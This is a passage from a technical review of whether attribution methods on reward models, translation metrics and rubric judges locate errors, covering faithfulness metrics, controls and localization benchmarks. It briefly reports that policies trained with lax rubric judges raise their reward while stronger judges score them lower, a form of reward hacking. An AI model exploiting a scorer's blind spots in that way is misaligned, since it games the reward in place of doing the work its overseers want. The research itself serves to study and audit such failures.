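On the helpfulness pair, the feed-forward parts of the last three layers contributed most to Skywork-Reward's score, with the last contributing 5.60. The largest patching effects came from the first two layers, with the first feed-forward part highest at 30.31. Nadaf explains the difference by redundancy, since other pathways can compensate for a change in a late layer, but later layers can't recover what an early layer fails to supply.

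Redundancy probably isn't the whole explanation. No later layer can compensate for a change in the last one, yet Nadaf reports almost no patching effect for the late feed-forward parts. If such a part contributes similar amounts to both responses, exchanging its activity would change little, even if the contribution is large. Patching an early layer also changes everything computed after it, whereas the attribution counts only what the layer adds directly to the final state. The two methods measure different quantities, so a low correlation between them doesn't prove that either is wrong.

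These results concern layers, not tokens, and three pairs per model are too few for a general estimate. But the results do show that an attribution can add up exactly to a reward score and still fail to predict the effect of an intervention. A similar study of tokens would need many preference pairs and an intervention that the attribution method doesn't use.

### Controls for a credible test

The most basic control is a random order. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends comparing an attribution with a random order and with the best order a search can find. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) also tests random masks, to show that a classifier's score falls partly because isolated missing pixels make an image look strange. A random order can also expose a faulty metric. In Zhou and Shah's results,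 random rankings had the highest correlation along insertion (0.599), which they trace to a fundamental flaw in that metric.

A second control ranks tokens by position alone, for example from last to first. Credit can concentrate on the last token, as it did in Koo and colleagues' mixtures, so an attribution that does no better than last-to-first order may reflect only the position where the score is read. On the error-blind scorer, the deletion area is 0.34 for the correct attribution, 0.47 for last-to-first order and 0.50 for random orders, so position explains little of the correct attribution's advantage over random.

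Tests that remove whole sentences need a separate control for length. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 to its score per token, the top-ranked sentence has 60 tokens and the others have about 15. Removing the top sentence lowers the score by 0.6 through length alone, while removing a random sentence typically lowers it by 0.15. A length-matched control removes other sentences totaling 60 tokens from the same response.

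The remaining control is for how predictable a token is. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a language model gives it based on the preceding text. Surprising tokens are harder to guess from their context, so removing them usually loses more information. An attribution that ranked tokens only by surprisal might therefore do well on a deletion test without reflecting anything specific to the reward model.

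Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Much, Then Where*, controlled for surprisal in an experiment on language-model agents. Their method gives each action a positive or negative credit, then divides that credit among the action's tokens. A token's share depends on how much its probability changes when the context also includes the environment's response to the action.

They tested these shares in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, on 500 actions with positive credit and 500 with negative credit. In each action, they replaced the quarter of tokens with the largest shares, let the agent continue, and recorded the outcome, then did the same for the quarter with the smallest shares. They chose each replacement at random from tokens with the same part of speech and similar frequency. The table shows the outcome after replacing the top quarter minus the outcome after replacing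 the bottom quarter, in percentage points.

| Tokens ranked by | Actions with positive credit | Actions with negative credit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of credit | −13.7 | +7.9 |
| Surprisal | −4.8 | +2.3 |
| Share of credit, among tokens of similar surprisal | −10.2 | +6.1 |

As predicted, replacing high-share tokens harms good actions more, and improves bad ones more, than replacing other tokens does. Matching on surprisal removes only about a quarter of each difference. Ma and colleagues caution that verbs and object names tend to have large shares and also matter most to an action, a confound their matching doesn't fully remove.

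This experiment measures the agent's success, not a reward model's score, and calculates the shares from changes in token probabilities. The design would be easy to transfer to reward models, since one could replace tokens in a response and rescore it without any simulation. Matched replacements also keep the number of tokens the same, but a random noun can turn a true sentence into a false one, and the falsehood can itself change the score.

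Ma and colleagues added a control for training too, by shuffling the shares among the tokens of each action. This keeps the shares just as uneven but assigns them to the wrong tokens. The table gives success rates in three environments: ALFWorld, a simulated online shop and a set of science tasks.

| Division of credit within actions | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.0 | 82.4 | 48.9 |
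| Shuffled shares | 90.3 | 80.7 | 45.6 |
| Equal shares | 92.2 | 80.8 | 46.8 |

The full method beats shuffled shares in all three environments, but on ALFWorld it does no better than equal shares. Its 1.7-point lead over shuffled shares there probably arises because shuffling does harm by concentrating credit on the wrong tokens, rather than because the full method benefits from finding the right ones.

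## Whether a faithful attribution finds the error

Deletion and insertion curves, comprehensiveness, and sufficiency use only the reward model's own scores. Remove-and-retrain also uses preference labels, but a label records only which of two whole responses someone preferred. None of these tests uses information about where a response is wrong, so none of them can measure whether an attribution locates the error.

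Suppose water did boil at 90 °C at sea level, so that the false sentence in the four-sentence example was true. Both toy scorers would still give every partial response the same score, so every curve area and comprehensiveness value would also stay the same. Because these measurements don't depend on whether the response contains an error, they can't show that an attribution found one.

For example, the correct attribution for the error-blind scorer has the best possible deletion area but ranks the false sentence second and the two pleasantries last. A developer who looked for the mistake at the bottom of this ranking would delete a pleasantry and keep the false claim about 90 °C.

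### Four combinations of scorer and attribution

The table compares a faithful and an unfaithful attribution of the toy response for two reward models, one that penalizes the error and one that doesn't. Each model's unfaithful attribution is the faithful attribution for the other model. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are for the two units with the highest credit.

| Scorer | Credits of A, B, C, D | Faithful? | Deletion area (best possible) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Lowest credit |
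|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-aware | 0.5, −2.0, 2.0, 0.5 | Yes | −1.0 (−1.0) | 2.5 | −1.5 | B, the error |
| Error-aware | 0.5, 1.0, 2.0, 0.5 | No | 0.25 (−1.0) | 0 | 1.0 | A and D |
| Error-blind | 0.5, 1.0, 2.0, 0.5 | Yes | 0.34 (0.34) | 3.0 | 1.0 | A and D |
| Error-blind | 0.5, −2.0, 2.0, 0.5 | No | 0.41 (0.34) | 2.5 | 1.5 | B, the error |

The attribution that finds the false sentence does better on all three metrics when the scorer is error-aware, and the one that misses it does better when the scorer is error-blind. Both results are correct, because the metrics measure agreement with the scorer, but they don't show which kind of scorer a developer has. A scorer that added 2.0 for the false sentence and subtracted 2.0 for the correct sentence on altitude would produce the same results as the error-aware scorer, with the two sentences swapped. Remove-and-retrain ignores signs,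 so if it masked half of the units, it would mask B and C every time and wouldn't separate the four combinations.

Faithfulness tests are still useful for explaining why an attribution misses the error. In both middle rows a pleasantry has the lowest credit, which alone doesn't tell a developer whether the scorer overlooks the error or the attribution misrepresents a scorer that penalizes it. The deletion area distinguishes the two cases, since 0.34 is the best possible value for the error-blind scorer, while 0.25 is far from the error-aware scorer's best value of −1.0. The developer needs a better reward model in the first case and a better attribution method in the second.

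The last row shows the result if a developer presented a fact-checker's notes as an explanation of the error-blind scorer. Readers would find the error but misunderstand what the scorer rewards.

### When faithfulness implies localization

A faithful attribution locates an error if the error lowers the score, the fall appears at the error's own tokens, and nothing else in the response lowers the score as much. A short derivation shows how faithful the attribution has to be. Let dᵢ be the actual effect of unit i on the score, φᵢ its attribution, and ξ the largest discrepancy between them, so that |φᵢ − dᵢ| ≤ ξ for every unit. If e is the false unit and dⱼ − dₑ > 2ξ for every correct unit j, then

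φₑ ≤ dₑ + ξ < dⱼ − ξ ≤ φⱼ,

and the false unit has the lowest credit. A more faithful attribution makes ξ smaller. The gap dⱼ − dₑ depends only on the reward model and the response, so no improvement in the attribution can widen it.

The smallest gap for the error-aware scorer is 0.5 − (−2.0) = 2.5, so any attribution that is off by less than 1.25 finds the false sentence. The smallest gap for the error-blind scorer is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, so a perfectly accurate attribution always misses the false sentence, and only an inaccurate one could find it.

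The error must also cause the low credit. Without the two pleasantries, only B and C remain, and B has the lower credit even on the error-blind scorer. An evaluator would count this as a success, although the scorer rewards B. Correcting the error and rescoring the response would show that the error did not cause B's lower credit. The same test would also identify a scorer that penalizes every sentence containing a temperature, true or false.

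Ordinary training does little to make a reward model register an error where it occurs. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, ran into this problem when training process reward models using only the correctness of the final answer. After each step, their model estimates the probability that the solution so far contains an error. An early version used the highest of these probabilities as the prediction for the whole solution. The model soon made meaningful predictions only after the last step and gave a trivial value at every earlier step. The last estimate already draws on the entire solution, so training could succeed without the others. They now use a weighted average in which every step keeps some influence.

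Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, measured the same weakness in ordinary reward models. Their scores ordered 84% to 94% of held-out preference pairs correctly at the last token, but only 48% to 60% halfway through the responses. The first halves did contain useful information, since models that Nikulkov trained to predict the final score at every token reached up to 89% at the halfway point. A fall in an ordinary reward model's running score at a given token may therefore be mostly noise. The same pattern appears in two case studies in *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), where an outcome reward model's step scores jump around with little relation to where the solution goes wrong.

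Correct text can also lower a score. Nikulkov used one of the new models to score answers to "What is the capital of Italy?" Putting "It is" before "Rome" lowered the running score, apparently because the model gives direct answers higher scores. Adding the accurate phrase "also known as The Eternal City" also lowered the score, which recovered only partly by the end. In a longer response, penalties like these could easily exceed the penalty for a small factual error.

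### What an auditor needs

Jacovi and Goldberg are explicit that faithfulness was never meant to measure correctness, so none of this counts against faithfulness tests. An auditor who wants to know what a reward model rewards needs an accurate account of its faults. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Machine Translation* (2023) makes this point about translation metrics. If a metric relies on word lengths, an explanation that makes no linguistic sense can be more faithful than one that cites a mistranslated word.

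This reply is right for audits. An auditor of the error-blind scorer should see a credit of 1.0 for the sentence about 90 °C, because an attribution that marked the sentence as penalized would hide the defect. Audits can also uncover general biases without error labels. Christian and colleagues scored single tokens and found that reward models with similar training objectives differed greatly, and that the models were sensitive to the framing of the prompt in a way that resembles human cognitive biases. The reasons that He and colleagues extract from reward models include correct facts, but also explicit structure and added detail, and an auditor can ask whether each deserves a reward.

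A faithful attribution is also enough to predict, at least roughly, what a policy will learn, because training pushes the policy towards whatever raises the score. However, the credit for B reveals an error only to someone who knows the boiling point of water. To find factual errors that the reward model misses, an auditor therefore needs both a faithful attribution and an independent source of facts.

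The reply doesn't cover cases where the attribution itself is used to detect errors, such as highlighting probable mistakes for a reader, choosing which passage to rewrite, or deciding which tokens to penalize in training when a step is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest asking whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model, task or kind of input. Even a perfectly faithful attribution may not be good enough at finding errors, so it has to be tested against labeled errors like any other detector.

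### Measures of localization

Each measure below compares an attribution with labels that mark which text is wrong. The last two columns use the toy scorers' correct attributions.

| Measure | Definition | Error-aware | Error-blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit at 1 | Whether the unit with the lowest credit is wrong | Yes | No |
| Recall at K | Share of the K lowest-credit units that are wrong, where K is the number of wrong units | 1 | 0 |
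| AUC | Probability that a random wrong unit has lower credit than a random correct one | 1 | 0.33 |
| Span overlap | Size of the text that is both selected and labeled, divided by the size of the text that is either | 1 | 0 |
| Largest drop | Unit at which the running score falls most | B | No drop |

Hit at k usually counts a success if any of the k lowest-ranked tokens is wrong. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses the same name for a measure that counts a success if the largest drop lies within k tokens of the error.

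The hit rate expected by chance varies widely across responses. If two-thirds of a response is wrong, a random token is a hit two times out of three. AUC is easier to compare across responses because random credits average 0.5 whatever the share of errors, but it can look good when errors are rare and many correct tokens rank below them.

Overlap scores depend on how strictly boundaries must match. *DAMASHA* (2025) describes a system that detects AI-written passages within mixed texts. It scored about 0.98 token by token, but only 0.45 when each passage's boundaries had to match exactly. Accepting any passage with an overlap of at least 0.5 raised the score to 0.82. Most of the errors were shifts of a few tokens, which hardly matter when looking for a false sentence but matter a great deal when looking for one wrong digit.

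Some token receives the lowest credit even in a response with no errors, so detecting errors requires a threshold for flagging tokens and a test for false alarms. ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions labeled with the first wrong step, includes fully correct solutions for this purpose. If a is the share of flawed solutions in which a model finds the first wrong step, and b is the share of correct solutions it accepts, its score is F1 = 2ab/(a + b), so a model that flags a step in every solution scores zero.

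### Translation errors

Machine translation is a good place to test whether attributions locate errors, because quality models give a whole sentence one score, much as reward models do, and professional translators routinely correct or mark individual words. Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras (2021), in *Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction*, trained models to predict human ratings, from 0 to 100, of translations into English. They computed attributions for the words of each translation and compared them with the words a professional translator had changed. The tests used between 714 and 945 flawed sentences per language.

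| Method | Romanian: AUC | Romanian: hit at 1 | Estonian: AUC | Estonian: hit at 1 | Nepali: AUC | Nepali: hit at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Attention | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| LIME | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Translation model's word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
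| Model trained on word labels | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

Integrated gradients and attention clearly find more errors than chance, which is evidence that quality models can be sensitive to errors and that attributions can locate them. The Nepali hit rates are high mainly because 65% of the words in those sentences were wrong.

Much of this success is possible without any information about the quality model. Word probabilities from the system that produced the translation match integrated gradients on Romanian by AUC and beat them on Estonian. Fomicheva and colleagues also found that in sentences with low predicted quality, the words with the highest attributions tend to be rare. The attributions may therefore be accurate partly because translation systems often get rare words wrong.

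LIME was barely better than random on Romanian and Nepali, although it had the best comprehensiveness of the ordinary methods in Zhou and Shah's tests on a sentiment classifier. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the models and tasks differ. Fomicheva and colleagues explain that LIME works on the input words themselves, whereas a translation error is visible only in context. The other methods worked on the network's internal states, which combine each word with its context, and the team used development data to choose the layer. If they chose the layer by how well it located errors, these methods had an additional advantage over LIME.

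A second set of quality models was trained to predict the share of words that a translator would change. On Romanian, both models' predictions correlated about equally well with their targets (0.84 and 0.82), but integrated gradients had a hit rate of 0.72 on the model of human ratings and 0.61 on the other. On Estonian, the hit rates were 0.61 and 0.66, respectively. A model's accuracy on whole sentences evidently doesn't determine how well its attributions locate errors.

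To get a model that was almost certainly sensitive to errors, the team inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped random words in half of a set of human translations and trained a classifier to recognize the altered sentences. It did so almost perfectly (F1 of 0.97). In the classifier's later layers, the wrong words received higher attributions than the others, as one would expect from a model sensitive to errors.

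*The Inside Story* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) studied COMET and UniTE, two metrics that also take a human reference translation as input. It compared attributions with error spans that experts marked in translations from English to German, English to Russian, and Chinese to English. For COMET, the similarity between each translated word and the closest word in the reference located errors best, with an average AUC of 0.679 and a recall of 0.352. Attention multiplied by gradients had an AUC of 0.669 and a recall of 0.295, and gradient size had an AUC of 0.582 and a recall of 0.250.

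The similarity method uses COMET's internal word representations but not its score. Changing only the layers that turn these representations into a score would leave the similarities the same but could completely change the correct attribution. The method found errors well because it compared the translation with a correct one, the reference. Access to a reference also helped UniTE, where recall for attention multiplied by gradients rose from 0.294 with only the source text to 0.351 with only the reference.

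Rei and colleagues then corrupted correct translations to create 2,610 examples with serious errors. COMET's explanations had trouble with negations, names and numbers, which would include writing 90 for 100. The researchers see this as a possible weakness of the metric, and other studies they cite suggest the same. But their best method for explaining COMET doesn't use the score, so the method could also be why an explanation misses an error. Checking how much COMET lowers its score for each type of error would distinguish between these two causes.

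### Errors in reasoning

Fanconi and colleagues trained a model to give each token of a worked solution a reward, using solutions by people or strong language models as positive examples. To test whether these rewards could locate an error, they took correct solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and changed one number or arithmetic sign but kept the final answer. They looked for the largest drop in reward from one token to the next. The dense version learned from every token, and the interval version from every fifteenth. The table gives how often the largest drop was close enough to the altered token, with the chance level in parentheses.

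| Base model | Dense, within 1 token (%) | Dense, within 7 tokens (%) | Interval, within 7 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6 (11.4) | 54.9 (31.3) | 65.5 (52.3) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 65.8 (12.1) | 80.6 (33.1) | 86.1 (56.0) |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.0 (11.7) | 70.3 (31.8) | 78.9 (52.9) |

The highest figure is 86.1%, but chance alone would give 56.0%, so the dense results within one token are much stronger evidence. However, the training data included solutions with flipped signs and altered numbers as negative examples, so the model was trained on the kinds of error in the test. For errors that arise naturally, the paper gives selected examples, including one in which the reward falls sharply at a wrong subtraction. The test also uses rewards the model produces for each token, not attributions of a single score for the whole solution.

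Nikulkov reports two comparisons on ProcessBench that come closer to the four combinations. The models in all but the last row of the table are based on Llama 3.1 8B and were trained to predict the final score at every token.

| Training data | Source of step scores | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical solutions, final answers only | Changes in the running score | 44.9 |
| Mathematical solutions, final answers only | Attention-based credit | 24.7 |
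| General preference pairs | Changes in the running score | 23.7 |
| Mathematical solutions with step labels (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B) | Step scores | 73.5 |

The top two rows come from the same reward model, so the difference of 20.2 points must come from how credit is extracted. The first and third rows use the same type of method on models that learned different things, and they differ slightly more, by 21.2 points. The model trained on general preferences ordered about 92% of its held-out pairs correctly, which again shows that this accuracy guarantees little about finding errors. ProcessBench contains only mathematics, though, and the same model might locate other kinds of errors better.

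Nikulkov's training method makes changes in the running score meaningful, which gives them an advantage over attention. There are no deletion tests, so we can't tell whether attention did badly because it was unfaithful or because a faithful account in terms of attention would look different. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* reports similar results for models trained only on final answers, with an average F1 of up to 40.2. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that such models still lag behind those trained on human step labels.

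Even an accurate step score may be too coarse to locate a wrong token. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) gave every token the score of its step and found that this located errors less precisely than a detector trained on individual tokens. According to the paper, a process reward model may give a moderate score to a step with a serious error because the surrounding steps look plausible.

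### Omissions and delayed errors

Some errors are omissions, which don't correspond to any token in the response. Suppose a reward model adds 2.0 for stating the boiling point, and a response leaves it out. Token attributions divide the difference between this response's score and the score of an empty response. The empty response also omits the boiling point, so neither score includes the 2.0, and no token receives a penalty for the omission. Treating the omission as a deduction of 2.0 gives the same result, because the deduction applies to both scores and cancels.

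An omission can change the running score, but not in a helpful place. Nikulkov observed that the score often jumps at the end-of-response marker, since until then the response could still supply the missing information. A penalty on that marker may be perfectly faithful, but it doesn't identify the missing information.

A reward model may also overlook the omission. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) studies language models that judge responses against a rubric, awarding points for each criterion. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires asking where the patient lives. The response only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still awards the points.

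To see how common this is, they took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion during training. Another language model, GPT-5.5, deleted everything that satisfied the criterion from each one and kept the generic statements. For comparison, it also made a second version that kept the required content and deleted generic statements. The table shows how often the judge still awarded the credit.

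| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The response lost its credit in only 18.0% and 30.2% of cases when the required content was deleted. Some edits may have left traces of the content, and an all-or-nothing award can hide a smaller change in the judge's confidence. Still, a faithful attribution for these judges would often assign little importance to the text the rubric was about, and a comprehensiveness test would confirm that the low importance was correct.

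The experiment removes text and rescores the response, as a deletion test does, but it uses the rubric instead of the attribution to choose what to remove. It therefore tests whether the judge is sensitive to what matters. Fan and Yoon also found that training with such judges can raise the reward while a panel of three stronger judges gives the policy lower scores. Their remedy changes the reward by capping the credit for each criterion at the lowest of three scores, which are for satisfying the requirement, containing the required content and supporting it with evidence.

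Other errors have a location, but people can reasonably disagree about it. In an example by Nikulkov, a solution goes from 2y = 2 to y = 2, then correctly adds 1 to get the wrong answer, x = 3. If an attribution gives "x = 3" the largest penalty, a test that accepts only the first error counts this as a miss, even though the attribution directs the reader to a false statement.

Jia and colleagues label the solution up to each step as either error-free or not, rather than judging later steps separately. Once an error occurs, the solution counts as wrong from that step on. This makes the first error well defined, but it doesn't suit solutions that correct themselves. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) instead estimates, at each step, the probabilities that sound reasoning goes wrong and that faulty reasoning recovers.

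Finding even the first error in a response can take considerable work. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed failures of language models on four benchmarks. Four other language models proposed the token at which each response went wrong, and people checked the proposals on which at least two agreed. The team then looked for an alternative token that would have put the response back on course. They obtained clear pairs of wrong and right tokens for only 17.0% to 40.7% of failures, depending on the benchmark. They computed attributions only after finding the errors, to explain why the model had preferred the wrong token, and the attributions were informative in some cases but not in others.

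### Both properties on the same model

No published study seems to report both faithfulness and error localization for the same reward model. The translation studies, the GSM8K experiment and Nikulkov's comparisons measure localization but don't include deletion tests. When an attribution misses the error in these studies, the cause could be the attribution, the model or both.

A study that measured both would need responses with labeled errors and a corrected version of each. The change in score after correction would show whether the model penalizes the error, a removal test would show whether the attribution is faithful, and the labels would show whether the lowest-ranked tokens are wrong. Each response would then fall into one of the four combinations. Omissions would need separate treatment because the corrected version contains text that the original lacks.

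The nearest evidence comes from language models that cite parts of their input to explain their answers. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) measured how well the cited passages agreed with those marked by people, and how comprehensive they were, which is a measure of faithfulness. It compared explanations in the language of the question with explanations in English. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, switching to English often increased agreement with people but tended to reduce comprehensiveness. For Qwen2.5-7B, agreement rose from 0.375 to 0.507 on Bengali, and comprehensiveness fell from 0.719 to 0.461 on Hindi. On a fact-checking task in Chinese, both fell. The results show that agreement with human labels can improve while faithfulness gets worse, although the labels here marked evidence rather than errors.
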